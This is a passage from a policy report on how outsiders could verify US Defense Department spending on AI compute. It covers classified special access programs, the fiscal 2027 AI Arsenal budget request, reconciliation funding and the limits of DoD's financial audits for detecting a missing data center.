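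DoD also had trouble deciding what to count. GAO surveyed 39 defense organizations and found no consistent definition of AI or method for identifying and tracking it. AI is often one component of a larger system, such as an aircraft, and has no budget line of its own. DoD's information technology budget rules also exempt many investments embedded in weapons. These problems would exist even if every program were public, and secrecy would add to them.

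Civilian agencies have made similar mistakes even without secrecy. FedScoop, a government technology news site, reported that nine agencies had listed research and development uses of AI that they were supposed to exclude. The agencies blamed staff errors and different readings of the guidance.

The center promised to add the classified work, the running-cost accounts and funding figures in a second phase. The official in charge warned that problems with the data could still leave the next report to Congress incomplete. GAO recommended that DoD write a plan covering all the effort's requirements and milestones.

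GAO has since closed that recommendation as implemented. After Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, OMB asked DoD how it would capture its AI investments, and DoD replied with a roadmap that included tasks and completion dates. GAO accepted the roadmap because the recommendation had asked for a plan. The decision does not show that DoD finished the inventory or added the classified programs, and GAO's explanation mentions neither.

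DoD has made some progress on definitions, issuing a common AI vocabulary in September 2023. GAO has now closed six of the seven recommendations in its review. The remaining one is that DoD define who is responsible for what when its organizations work together on AI. DoD moved its AI office under the research and engineering under secretary in August 2025 and was still updating the necessary documents a year later. It expects to finish by April 2027. Until then, it may be unclear who should follow up with an organization that reports nothing.

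### A civilian overseer without full access

Even a good list of programs is of limited use to an overseer who cannot get current information about them. GAO's *Special Operations Forces* (2026) describes this problem at Special Operations Command, which buys much of its own specialized equipment. An assistant secretary of defense is supposed to provide civilian oversight of those purchases.

The command had more than 80 active unclassified acquisition programs, and the assistant secretary's office had two positions for monitoring them. The office's staff actively followed 11 of the programs, fewer than 15%. In February 2025, the command's acquisition chief refused the staff's request to attend a briefing on a program that the assistant secretary had marked for special attention. That November, the staff learned of a two-day meeting about another such program only after it had happened.

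The command said it had already shared the same information as before in the open part of its monthly reviews, and that the November meeting involved sensitive discussions with contractors. Both explanations may be true, but the staff could not use the command's online portal to fill the gaps. The portal had no total cost estimate for any of the eight programs GAO examined that had to provide one. DoD agreed to write clear rules for access and to specify how often programs must update their costs.

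GAO's findings concern unclassified programs, so they do not show that anyone hid a SAP. But the same assistant secretary is also the cognizant authority for the command's SAPs. Audacy, a radio company, reported in its coverage of an earlier GAO review that the assistant secretary's office had too few staff for that role and had handed some SAPs back to the command it oversees.

### Finding what the list leaves out

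The March report gives both the total request for SAPs and an estimate for each program, so a cleared reader can check whether the programs add up to the total. For example, if the total were $30 billion and the listed programs came to $28 billion, the missing $2 billion might belong to waived programs, in which case the committee leaders should have the details. If they did not, DoD would need to explain the difference.

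Changes from year to year can also reveal gaps. If last year's report listed a program with a projected cost of $200 million a year until 2031 and this year's omits it, DoD should be able to show that the program ended, moved or received a waiver. A sudden rise in an old program's cost might mean that DoD has added new work to it.

Neither check would find a program that DoD had left out of both the total and the list. To find one, a verifier needs records kept for some other purpose. DoD's rules for SAPs produce several such records in which a secret data center should leave a trace.

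| Record | Why the data center should appear | How a verifier might still miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved SAP facilities | DoD approves the places that handle SAP material, and the central office lists them each year by installation and contractor location | One facility can serve many programs |
| Approved computer systems | Officials must authorize systems that process SAP information | Thousands of chips may count as one system |
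| Personnel access | The central office records who has access to SAPs | People with access to an umbrella usually inherit access to what is below it |
| Contract security forms | Contractors need one before they receive SAP information | Classified forms for unacknowledged SAPs go to a separate security office |
| Retired equipment | DoD's chief information officer collects and destroys old SAP computers | Chips appear only at the end of their lives |

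The contract records may become harder to search. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the successor to the Defense Investigative Service, is due to lose its remaining role in inspecting SAP contractors by July 2029. Each DoD organization will use another security office for inspections. This extends the 1980s carve-outs to all SAP contracts. A verifier who wanted a full list of contractor sites would have to combine records from several offices.

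Comparing two lists can also give a rough estimate of what is missing from both. Suppose the facility records show 60 computing sites and the contract records show 40, with 30 sites on both. The contract records therefore include half of the sites on the facility list. If they include half of all sites, the total is

60 × 40 ÷ 30 = 80.

The two lists together contain 70 different sites, so about 10 are probably on neither. This method, which ecologists also use to estimate animal populations, assumes that being on one list does not make a site more likely to be on the other. That is doubtful here. An office that keeps a site off one list for security reasons may well keep it off the other, in which case more than 10 sites are missing from both.

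For this reason, a verifier should include at least one record that the SAP offices do not control, such as payments, electricity use or a chip supplier's deliveries. Such records could also lead the verifier to a classified data center outside the SAP system, which would not appear in any record in the table. A mismatch between records would show the verifier where to look, but it would not prove concealment, since a site might serve several programs or have a different name in each record.

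Someone must have enough access to make the comparison. Each year, the Deputy Secretary approves a list of positions whose holders can see all of DoD's special access programs. These officials could compare the records without any new clearances, although they would be checking their own department.

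## Finding AI money in the defense budget

A program office might keep a data center off a list of programs, but it still needs money from Congress and has to pay suppliers. A verifier can try to follow that money. The public budget shows how much DoD requests in total, but often not what an AI project would buy. For fiscal 2027, DoD requested $29.5 billion for AI data centers in a line called Major Equipment. By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of it.

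### From request to invoice

A dollar for AI normally passes through five stages:

1. **Request.** DoD sends Congress lists of budget lines, with books that justify them. Research lines are called program elements, and each has its own code. Equipment and running costs have separate lists.
2. **Appropriation.** Congress gives DoD authority to spend up to a set amount from each account. Committee tables divide the account among its lines, and a classified annex does the same for secret programs.
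3. **Release.** OMB and DoD's comptroller release the money to the organization that will spend it.
4. **Contract.** The organization signs a contract, which commits the government to pay.
5. **Invoice.** The contractor sends a bill and the government pays it.

These stages can be years apart. DoD usually has three years to sign contracts with procurement money, two with research money and one with operations money. Some contracts it signs in 2027 will therefore use money from earlier budgets, and it may not commit some of its 2027 money to contracts until 2029.

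Anyone can read the unclassified parts of the first two stages. The main public source for contracts is a federal spending database. DoD's entries appear there after a 90-day delay, and classified contracts normally don't appear. Invoices aren't public.

### What DoD requested for fiscal 2027

The defense chapter of the president's budget, *Department of War*, mentions "historic investments" in AI but gives no amount. The amounts are in the department's overview of its mandatory request, which covers $350 billion that the department wants outside the annual appropriations acts. A spreadsheet at the back of the overview matches each initiative to its budget lines.

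| Initiative | Budget line | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | Major Equipment, Office of the Secretary of Defense | $29.5 billion |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | Sovereign AI Infrastructure, Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) | $4.2 billion |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | DISA operations | $12.3 billion |
| AI-Enabled Deterrence | Multi-Domain Joint Operations | $2.4 billion |
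| AI Pace Setting Projects | Alpha-1 Development Activities | $0.5 billion |

The first three lines add up to $46 billion, so the $29.5 billion and $4.2 billion figures are separate parts of that total. DISA, which runs DoD's global network, would receive the money in two of the three lines. The $29.5 billion is for what DoD calls the AI Arsenal.

Only the $4.2 billion line has "artificial intelligence" in its title. Early coverage by two news sites, MeriTalk and Defence Blog, gave only that figure, which is 9% of the total.

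Small discrepancies between published figures also have ordinary explanations. Federal Budget IQ's *DISA's Expanding Budget* puts DISA's mandatory operations request at $12.4 billion instead of $12.3 billion. The difference matches an $85 million request to repair DISA's facilities, which DoD lists under a different initiative.

The Department of War's *Procurement, Defense-Wide* (2026) is the justification book for the largest line. The department plans to build several hardened data centers at the same time and fill them with an "initial fleet" of advanced GPUs and AI supercomputers. The data centers would be accredited as Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities, secure spaces for handling the most sensitive intelligence. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the infrastructure would support AI across the federal government, so the military might not be the only user.

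The book does not give the number of sites, their locations, chip quantities, unit prices or contractors. The cost table for the AI Arsenal shows a request of 0.000 because it covers only annual appropriations, and the $29.5 billion appears in the remarks below it. Software that collected figures from the tables would record DoD's largest AI purchase as zero.

DoD gives more detail about much smaller purchases. The same book lists a classified order for 11 pieces of radiation-detection equipment at $98,000 each, though it keeps the contractor and location secret. The mandatory request also includes $9 million to renovate six housing units and gives their building numbers.

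One reason for the difference is the account DoD chose. DoD normally justifies military construction project by project, with a place and a cost for each. The AI Arsenal includes new buildings, but none of the $46 billion is in a military construction account. Another possible reason is that DoD may not have chosen the sites when it wrote the request, since the AI Arsenal's entry is titled "Strategy Development."

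DoD's equally broad plans for the remaining money include a central site for training models, regional computing centers near its military commands, and portable computing in containers. DoD describes the infrastructure as government-owned but also plans to invest in some facilities that contractors would own and operate. A verifier would need to know how much money goes to each arrangement, since a contractor's chips may never enter DoD's property records.

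### How AI money disappears from view

Classification hides some of the spending. The public description of the $2.4 billion for AI-Enabled Deterrence is that it "will accelerate disruptive capabilities," and the details are held at a higher classification. The amount is public, but a reader can't tell whether it would buy chips, software or weapons. For other secret work, DoD may publish only a line called "Classified Programs," which does not reveal that AI is involved.

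AI can also be part of a larger purchase. DoD requested $53.6 billion for drones and defenses against them, including $4.5 billion for software and control systems that let autonomous machines work together. Most people would call some of that AI, but DoD counts it under drones. Service contracts cause a similar problem. According to the DoD CIO's *In the News*, DISA awarded a $931 million agreement in November 2025 for data center modernization and cloud computing. That is close to the cost of the hypothetical data center, but the total does not show how much was for accelerators or for AI more broadly.

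Software is often harder to find in the budget than hardware. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) writes that military commands buy most of their AI tools from operations accounts, which also pay for training and maintenance. Lackey's company sells such tools and would benefit from a dedicated budget line, but GAO also found that DoD's AI inventory was missing work funded from these accounts. The White House's emergency funding request in June 2026 included $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy," but Lackey notes that it did not specify which capabilities the money would buy.

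People also disagree about what counts as AI. GAO found no consistent definition across DoD, and DoD's 2023 common vocabulary does not label every budget line. An analyst can therefore get very different totals from the fiscal 2027 request, depending on the definition used.

| What the analyst counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Procurement lines with "artificial intelligence" in the title | $4.2 billion |
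| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $46.0 billion |
| All three initiatives that DoD labels as AI | $48.9 billion |
| AI and joint command-and-control systems | $58.5 billion |
| AI and drones | $102.5 billion |

Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* gives the $58.5 billion figure, which groups AI with the networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons. The $46 billion figure is a better starting point for estimating compute, because the wider totals include much besides data centers. But the $46 billion would leave out any computers in the drone program and the secret deterrence work.

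### Independent estimates

Earlier estimates of DoD's AI spending are much smaller. The Congressional Research Service put DoD's unclassified AI investments at about $1.8 billion for fiscal 2024. Jacob Larson and colleagues at the Brookings Institution searched for federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" in the description and found that DoD had committed about $557 million by August 2023. Those contracts could be worth about $4.3 billion if DoD used all the options in them.

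These figures differ partly because they measure different stages of spending. A budget request is what DoD hopes to receive, a commitment is what it has agreed to pay, and a contract's potential value includes work DoD may never order. The Brookings method also misses any contract whose description mentions "machine learning" or "cloud services" but not AI, and any contract absent from the public database. But it counts the full value of a contract even if only part of the work involves AI.

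The $1.8 billion and $46 billion estimates cover different things, so using them to measure the change in DoD's AI spending over three years would be misleading. The $46 billion is a request, most of it for buildings, equipment and operations, and Greenberg Traurig describes it as a multi-year investment. The $1.8 billion budget estimate covers a single year and came before DoD planned anything like the AI Arsenal. A useful comparison would apply the same definition of AI spending to the same stage of spending in each year.

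### How much of the budget is secret

The US government publishes two totals for intelligence spending each year. The National Intelligence Program pays for the CIA, the National Security Agency and other national intelligence work, while the Military Intelligence Program supports military operations. For fiscal 2024, Congress gave them $76.5 billion and $29.8 billion, or $106.3 billion together. Officials publish almost no breakdown of these totals, so the public can't tell from them how much went to AI.

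Much of the national program's money is inside DoD's budget, so adding the intelligence total to DoD's total would count it twice. The intelligence figures also exclude secret programs that aren't for intelligence, such as a new aircraft or missile, so they can't be used to estimate spending on SAPs.

Analysts estimate spending on secret weapons from DoD's lists of research and procurement budget lines. They add up the lines with titles such as "Classified Programs," then compare the visible lines with the published total for each account. If an account totals $40 billion and its visible lines add up to $33 billion, the other $7 billion is probably classified. This method misses secret work funded through ordinary lines. It can also mislead readers about who spends the money, because the Air Force's budget includes tens of billions of dollars that pass to other agencies.

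The answer also depends on how an analyst defines "classified." In the Department of War's $350 billion mandatory request, programs whose details are at a higher classification total $15.7 billion. Adding programs with only *additional* details at a higher classification raises the total to $87 billion, mostly because of drones and the Golden Dome missile defense system. The costs of both groups are public, and only some of the details are secret.

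Neither count includes the $46 billion for AI infrastructure, because DoD does not refer readers to classified details about it. DoD may still have left out the sites and quantities to keep them secret, but it has not said so. Congress could ask for an unclassified breakdown before assuming that releasing one would be harmful.

### What reconciliation changes

DoD asked for all of the $46 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills with a simple majority. Budget officials call the money "mandatory" because it comes from a law other than the annual appropriations acts, not because Congress has to provide it.

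In an ordinary year, the appropriations committees review DoD's request line by line and publish tables showing what they changed. DoD generally needs their approval to move large sums between lines, and must return the next year for more money. Federal Budget IQ explains that under reconciliation, the committees that write defense policy would have jurisdiction instead. They could provide several years of funding at once, which would give Congress fewer occasions to ask what DoD had bought.

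Congress used this method in 2025 to give DoD about $150 billion, most of it available until September 2029. Washington Technology's *A $1.5 trillion defense budget* (2026) cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that DoD will spend another $42 billion of this money in 2027. A verifier who looked only at the 2027 appropriations act would miss this spending.

DoD's budget tables also label the ordinary funds for fiscal 2026 "enacted" but the reconciliation funds a "spend plan." An enacted amount is what Congress provided for a budget line, whereas a spend plan shows how DoD intends to divide a larger sum. A verifier would need to check later versions of the plan to see whether that division had changed.

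Congress can be specific about AI spending in a reconciliation law. The 2025 law set aside $250 million to expand Cyber Command's AI work and $200 million for automation and AI to speed up DoD's financial audits. Congress could also list each AI data center in a future law, or withhold money until DoD reported the number of accelerators at each site.

Supporters reasonably argue for flexibility because AI chips improve quickly and a purchase plan can be out of date before Congress approves it. But DoD can stay flexible about which chips it buys without keeping the amount spent at each site secret. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee objects that one-time money is a poor basis for lasting programs and calls for steady yearly increases instead. The objection applies to data centers too, since they need electricity,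 staff and replacement chips long after DoD has paid for the first chips. The AI Arsenal's justification gives no costs for later years.

### What Congress did with the request

The reconciliation plan met resistance in the Senate almost from the start. In April, Senator Lindsey Graham, who chairs the Senate Budget Committee, left extra defense money out of a reconciliation bill, according to *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* (Liang, 2026). Senator Mitch McConnell, who chairs the subcommittee that funds DoD, preferred ordinary appropriations. In June, senators warned that relying on reconciliation was "a terrible risk," according to *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026).

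The Senate Appropriations Committee has since tried to save part of the request. Its bill would move nearly $69 billion of the proposed mandatory spending into the annual budget, according to the committee's *Defense, 2027*. That includes $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, and the committee also moved some multiyear munitions contracts. A verifier can check for AI Arsenal money in the Major Equipment line. DoD requested only $213 million in annual funds for that line, so an increase of several billion dollars would need an explanation.

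Congress had not finished any of this by early December. It passed a stopgap law that froze defense spending levels until December 11 (Hadley, 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*). Stopgap laws normally prevent agencies from starting new programs such as the AI Arsenal. On November 23, *Coons* (Beinart, 2026) reported that Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on McConnell's subcommittee, thought Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation. He expected a final defense budget closer to $1 trillion than to the $1.45 trillion DoD wanted.

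The AI Arsenal was therefore still a proposal, and an estimate of DoD's compute based on the $46 billion would include chips that DoD had no money to buy. Even if the request fails, DoD could build a smaller version. It already buys GPU clusters with money from other accounts, and it can move some money between programs, within limits set by Congress. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that DoD's technology chief has discussed cutting older weapons to protect drone spending if reconciliation fails. DoD might make similar cuts to fund computing.

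### Following $1 billion

Suppose Congress eventually funds the AI Arsenal and DoD spends $1 billion of the money on the hypothetical data center. It pays $700 million for accelerators and other equipment, $200 million for the building, and $100 million to a contractor to run the site. The table shows what each verifier could see.

| Stage | Public, civilian AI regulator and foreign governments | Cleared congressional staff | Cleared auditors |
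|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The $29.5 billion line, but not the site | The site's cost, if DoD lists it separately or staff ask | DoD's internal estimate |
| Appropriation | The total for the line | The classified annex or spend plan | The same, plus DoD's working papers |
| Release | Usually nothing useful | Occasional reports from DoD | Transfers to the spending organization |
| Contract | An unclassified contract, if there is one | Usually only what DoD reports | The contract and its changes |
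| Invoice | Nothing | Usually nothing, unless staff ask | Bills, payments and delivery records |

The public can no longer identify the data center at the first stage, because its cost is about 3% of a budget line that doesn't list sites. A later construction contract might provide a clue, but it probably wouldn't mention accelerators. A civilian regulator or a foreign government would normally see no more than the public.

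Cleared congressional staff could trace the money further, especially if DoD's yearly report on SAPs listed the data center separately. They would probably lose track of it at the contract stage, where DoD might combine the equipment with orders for other sites. If the program had a waiver, most of them would not know enough to ask about it.

An auditor with access to the program could in principle trace spending to individual invoices. If the government bought the accelerators, the invoice and delivery record should show how many arrived. But if DoD bought computing time, a bill might list only "computing services, October, $20 million," without showing how many chips were used or whether the contractor also used them for other customers.

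DoD could close part of this gap by requiring contractors to list the accelerators' serial numbers and locations on each invoice. The auditor would still need accounting records that match the payment to the right contract, and DoD has often struggled to produce them.

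## What the Pentagon's financial audits can establish

DoD's financial auditors work from the same payment, contract and property records that a verifier would use to trace AI spending. DoD has failed all nine of its department-wide audits, largely because those records are incomplete or don't match one another. The law requires DoD to pass by the end of 2028, but a verifier might learn little about AI from a pass.

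### How the audit works

The larger organizations and funds within DoD, called reporting entities, prepare their own financial statements, and auditors give a separate opinion on each set. DoD's Office of Inspector General then tests the organizations that have no audit of their own and gives an opinion on the whole department. For fiscal 2025 this took more than 1,600 auditors, according to DoW OIG's *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (2026). (The office now also uses the initials DoW.)

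Besides a clean opinion or a disclaimer, an audit can result in a qualified opinion, which means the statements are reliable except for a major problem in one part, or an adverse opinion, which means they are not a fair picture of the finances. Every department-wide opinion from fiscal 2018 to 2025 was a disclaimer. In one respect, a disclaimer is less informative than an adverse opinion, because auditors without enough evidence can't say whether the figures are right or wrong. A disclaimer does not necessarily mean that anyone misused money, as Deccan Herald's *Pentagon fails its financial audit for the sixth straight year* pointed out.

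Auditors can gather evidence in two ways. In a controls-based audit, they test the procedures that should keep the records accurate, such as a rule that one person orders equipment and another confirms its arrival. If the procedures work, auditors can check a fairly small sample of items. In a substantive audit, they test the balances directly by counting equipment and comparing entries with invoices and contracts. They must check many more items, because they can't assume that the procedures have caught most errors.

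Sampling is a powerful way to test existence. Suppose the records for the hypothetical data center list 20,000 accelerators, but 200 of them have disappeared. An auditor picks 300 serial numbers at random and looks for those chips. The chance that all 300 are there is about

0.99^300 = 5%.

The auditor therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one gap after checking only 1.5% of the chips.

The same sample cannot show whether the list is complete. If the site also held 200 unrecorded accelerators, the auditor could check every chip on the list without finding them.

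### Nine years of results

The department-wide result has not changed since 2018, but more reporting entities now pass. The 2018 figures below come from *DOD Financial Management*, the 2026 testimony of GAO's Asif Khan to a House subcommittee. The 2023 figures come from Deccan Herald, and the 2024 and 2025 figures come from the inspector general (DoD OIG and DoW OIG). The 2026 figures come from DoD's chief financial officer, Jules Hurst, as reported by The Straits Times.

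| Fiscal year | Separate audits | Clean opinions | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24 | 6 | 2 qualified, 16 disclaimers |
| 2023 | 29 | 7 | 1 qualified, 18 disclaimers, 3 late |
| 2024 | 24 | 11 | 1 qualified, 12 disclaimers |
| 2025 | 22 | 11 | 1 qualified, 9 disclaimers, 1 without an opinion |
| 2026 | 25 | 14, including some not yet issued | 11 without a clean opinion |

The totals are not strictly comparable. The inspector general's 2025 count leaves out classified entities, for example, while Khan counts 28 entities for the same year. Some opinions also arrive long after the fiscal year ends on September 30. The inspector general sent out the Marine Corps' fiscal 2025 opinion on February 6, 2026, according to DoW OIG.

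In early December 2026, DoD's main claim about fiscal 2026 was still partly a forecast. Hurst said that the 14 passing entities held 56% of the department's assets, the first time that clean opinions had covered a majority. But that percentage includes opinions that auditors are not due to give until January and February 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026), which is based on DoD's announcement.

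The share of assets held by entities that pass their audits also overstates how much the passing audits cover spending relevant to AI. One of the newly passing entities is a health care fund for military retirees, which holds investments and owes benefits but doesn't buy supercomputers. In fiscal 2025, the entities with disclaimers held at least 43% of DoD's assets but at least 64% of its budgetary resources, the money available to spend. They included the general funds of the Army, Navy and Air Force, which pay for most of what those services do.

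DoD's reported assets have grown from nearly $3 trillion in fiscal 2020 (Defense Daily's *Pentagon Fails Audit Again*) to $4.1 trillion in 2024 (Reason's *Pentagon Fails 7th Audit in a Row*) and $4.65 trillion in 2025. In 2020 DoD expected to pass a financial audit by 2027. The current legal deadline is December 31, 2028.

The number of material weaknesses is a poor measure of progress. Auditors found 20 across the department in 2018, 28 in 2024 and 26 in 2025. The latest fall came about because DoD resolved one weakness and merged another with others, according to Department of War's *Other Information*. The resolved weakness concerned accounts for foreign military sales and aid, which DoD showed did not belong in its financial statements. That may well be correct accounting, but it removed the accounts from the audit without showing that their records were sound.

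The auditors issued 2,485 individual findings in fiscal 2025, down from 2,912 a year earlier. But 1,911 of these repeated findings from earlier years, and 622 had come back every year since 2018. DoD had no planned completion date for fixing 929 of them.

### Weaknesses that would affect an AI data center

Several of the 26 weaknesses that the DoD Office of Inspector General describes for fiscal 2025 concern records that a verifier of AI spending would need:

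- DoD could not show that the equipment on its books existed or that the books were complete. Accelerators that the government owns would normally fall into this category.
- It could not match its figures for government property in contractors' hands with its own property systems. This would affect government chips at a site that a contractor runs.
- It had not identified or disclosed all its leases, so a rented data center could be missing too.
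- It could not produce a full list of the transactions behind the lines in its statements.
- It reported $18.9 billion in unspent funds as spent.

The spending error is about 19 times the cost of the hypothetical data center. It is directly relevant to the claim that DoD spent the money as it reported, because a verifier who relied on those reports would have looked for purchases that had not happened yet.

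AI money would also pass through one of the weakest parts of DoD's accounts. More than 50 defense agencies and programs, including DISA, share a group of Treasury accounts called Treasury Index 97. DoD could not support the group's opening balance, meaning it could not adequately document how much the accounts held at the start of the year. DISA would receive $16.5 billion of the proposed AI infrastructure money, and the $29.5 billion AI Arsenal request is in a defense-wide procurement account that uses the same index.

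At the end of each reporting period, accountants also change entries to correct errors or make two sets of records agree. DoD's changes exceeded $859 billion in the last two quarters of fiscal 2025, and auditors found that the department lacked controls to ensure that staff had documented and approved them. Accountants can move the same dollar several times, so the total doesn't mean that $859 billion disappeared. But a verifier who found that $1 billion had moved from "equipment" to "services" might be unable to learn why.

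DoD did not have a complete and accurate list of its financial systems. The inspector general's publications give two counts of major systems, 297 and more than 426, while Reuters reported about 149 in November 2026. These counts probably use different definitions, and DoD has been retiring old systems, but the uncertainty makes it harder to know where to look for a payment.

The audits do improve the records. From fiscal 2019 to 2023, DoD organizations found more than $16 billion in previously untracked assets while taking inventory for the audits, according to Khan. Searching an area that auditors have rarely visited could therefore uncover many more untracked assets.

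### The F-35 spare parts

The closest known parallel to a missing data center is the Global Spares Pool, a worldwide stock of parts for the F-35 fighter. DoD left the pool's assets out of its fiscal 2025 financial statements, an omission the auditors called a material misstatement. Tanya Noury, in Military Times, quoted the auditors' finding that DoD lacked the reliable data to verify the assets' existence, completeness or value. DoW OIG lists the value of the F-35 parts and equipment as "undetermined."

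DoD had not entered the F-35 assets in the property system that it must use to track equipment from purchase to disposal. It therefore had no reliable total to report in its financial statements, and auditors had no complete list to sample from. Hurst has said that what was in the field did not match what was on the books.

Accelerators could be missing from the accounts in the same way. If DoD paid a contractor to buy and install 20,000 of them, the contractor might keep an excellent inventory for its own use. But unless someone copied it into DoD's property system, DoD's balance sheet would omit the chips, even though they were all in their racks.

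The comparison is limited because F-35 parts are scattered around the world and move often, while most data-center chips stay in one building for years. An inspector with access to the hypothetical data center could count its chips much more easily than the parts in the spares pool.

However, the F-35 is DoD's largest acquisition program and one of its best known. Auditors could tell that a large stock of parts was missing from DoD's accounts because they knew it had hundreds of aircraft to maintain. A secret data center has no visible fleet from which auditors could infer an omission. The F-35 case therefore shows that DoD can omit a very large group of assets even when the program is well known, but it does not show that auditors would notice a similar omission in a program they had never heard of.

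### DoD's new audit strategy

DoD changed its approach in 2026 after concluding that it could not fix its controls by the deadline. Hurst called the change "the most important development" of the year, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon fails 9th audit, asserts path towards clean books in 2028*. In March, the Secretary of Defense ordered the comptroller to set up a central task force, which now directs work that the military services used to manage more independently.

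The task force is concentrating on the balances large enough to decide the overall audit opinion, including physical assets and cash at the Treasury. Auditors will test those balances directly and rely less on DoD's controls. DoW OIG expects them to visit every significant installation and check the location and condition of the inventory there. Newsroom America reports that more than 300 contract auditors are already checking stock in warehouses, and DoD says they are helping to fix the F-35 records.

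DoD also plans to cut the number of separate audit opinions from 25 to eight. Its first goal is to pass a fiscal 2027 audit of a combined working capital fund, which pays for operations that sell supplies and services to the rest of the department. MilitarySpot's *DoW Has Plans for a Clean Audit by FY28* describes this as preparation for the department-wide audit a year later. Starting in fiscal 2027, an outside accounting firm will conduct both audits under the inspector general's supervision.

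Hurst argues that other large departments already use outside firms and that these firms can analyze data faster without making the tests less valid. In his view, passing the audit is "ultimately a time problem," because AI lets auditors test more data. DoD has drawn records from 61 core systems into a newer data platform and uses AI tools from Palantir and xAI to match and document transactions. It has invested the $200 million from the 2025 reconciliation law in such tools and expects the whole audit effort to cost $1.7 billion in fiscal 2027.

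These tools could make it much quicker to match a $20 million payment with the right invoice, but they are less useful for finding a chip that nobody has recorded.

Khan accepts that the strategy may work by 2028, but doubts that the improvement would last. DoD would put off repairing important controls for at least two years. Its managers could still lack reliable figures between audits, and it would have to repeat the expensive manual checks to keep passing. Khan also warns that the pressure to pass could encourage staff to cut corners while DoD's budget may be growing quickly and its program for managing fraud is weak.

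Auditing standards do not require auditors to rely on an organization's controls, so the new approach is legitimate. It has an advantage for counting chips because it sends people to look at equipment, but the count starts to go out of date when they leave. If the hypothetical data center replaced a quarter of its accelerators each year, 5,000 entries would be wrong by the next annual count unless its staff recorded every arrival and removal. To know where the chips are between counts, a verifier needs the controls that DoD is postponing.

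### What the Marine Corps achieved

The Marine Corps is the best evidence for DoD's strategy. It received clean opinions for fiscal years 2023 through 2025, so DoD can no longer argue that a military service is too unusual to pass an audit. The first clean opinion followed a two-year audit that gave staff more time to correct records. Auditors made more than 70 site visits and tested about 26 million assets, including ammunition and military equipment.

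The Marine Corps is small by DoD's standards, however, with just over 1% of the department's assets, or about $50 billion. DoD's physical assets alone are worth $1.3 trillion, about 26 times as much. If the number of site visits rose in proportion, auditors would need about

70 × 26 = 1,820 visits.

This is only a rough guide, because auditors might cover more property per visit at a large base. But the Army, Navy and Air Force have far more transactions to test, and Khan doubts there will be enough trained people to test them.

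The Marine Corps still has seven material weaknesses, three of them in its computer systems. It passed its audit because auditors did enough work to support the year-end balances despite unreliable controls. A service can therefore receive a clean opinion and still have the kind of weaknesses that would make a month-by-month record of accelerators untrustworthy.

### Could DoD pass with a data center missing?

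A clean opinion allows for errors below a certain size, which auditors call the materiality threshold. The hypothetical data center cost $1 billion, so as a share of DoD's fiscal 2025 assets it comes to

$1 billion ÷ $4.65 trillion = 0.02%.

The inspector general's auditors follow the federal *Financial Audit Manual*, among other standards, according to the Department of War's *Financial Section*. Editions of the manual have traditionally suggested starting with 3% of a base such as total assets when setting materiality. For the department, that would be about $140 billion, enough for 140 data centers at $1 billion each.

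Auditors might well choose a smaller base, since much of what DoD owns is money at the Treasury and other claims on the government. If they used only the $1.3 trillion in physical assets, 3% would be $39 billion, still more than the entire AI Arsenal request. Auditors also set lower limits for individual tests, because several small errors can add up to a large one. But even 0.03% of total assets, a hundredth of the traditional figure, would be $1.4 billion, and the data center would still fall below that.

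DoD could therefore receive a clean opinion with the data center missing from its balance sheet. Auditors who found the omission, however, would normally report it to managers and ask for a correction. The Congressional Research Service notes that auditors must also consider how visible and sensitive a program is when they set the threshold. They might therefore treat a secret AI facility they knew about as important despite its size.

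DoD's accounts would be more likely to omit a data center than the money spent on it. When DoD pays $1 billion, its cash balance at the Treasury falls, and its accountants have to record a reason. If they do not record a new asset, they will probably record a running cost such as "computing services" or "supplies." Total spending would then be correct, but the data center would be missing from the balance sheet.

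Correct accounting can produce the same result. Organizations usually treat a purchase as a long-term asset only if it costs more than a set amount, so DoD might properly record individual accelerators as running costs. Accountants also reduce the recorded value of equipment as it ages, so an accelerator could have a book value of zero and still be training models.

A separate audit of a smaller organization is more likely to catch the problem. A $1 billion data center would make up 10% of the assets of an agency with $10 billion, well above a 3% threshold of $300 million. But DoD plans to reduce the number of separate financial statements, which would end some of these smaller audits. DISA now has its own statements, and DoD expects an improved opinion on DISA's general fund in February 2027. However, the inspector general's office did not include DISA when it told GAO which separate audits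 it planned to continue. Auditors would still examine DISA as part of the whole department, where a $1 billion error matters much less to the opinion.

A clean opinion would still help a verifier, because it would mean that DoD could support its largest balances and match its cash with the Treasury's records, which would make individual payments easier to trace. But it would not verify DoD's spending on AI. The financial statements have no line for AI, and the figure for AI spending could be wrong by billions of dollars without changing the opinion. The detailed findings from the failed audits are more useful for checking AI spending, since they identify the records and controls that a verifier should not trust without further checks.

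Congress could ask for a separate audited statement of AI infrastructure, but under the usual approach to materiality, that audit could also pass with the hypothetical data center missing. If DoD received all $46 billion that it requested, a 3% threshold would be $1.4 billion. The statement would need a materiality limit in chips as well as dollars, perhaps 1% of the accelerators at each site. Auditors would still need outside records, such as suppliers' shipment data, to find a site that was not on the list.

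## Auditing the classified accounts

An audited statement of AI infrastructure that covered secret sites would have to be secret, but secrecy need not prevent the audit. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the DoD agency that builds and operates American spy satellites, received its 17th consecutive clean audit opinion for fiscal 2025 (NRO, 2025). DoD as a whole has never received one, although much of its property is far less secret.

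Auditors with the right clearances can test classified accounts in the usual way. The public may see different figures, because a federal accounting standard lets agencies alter their published accounts to protect classified information and forbids them from disclosing that they have done so.

### How agencies may alter their public accounts

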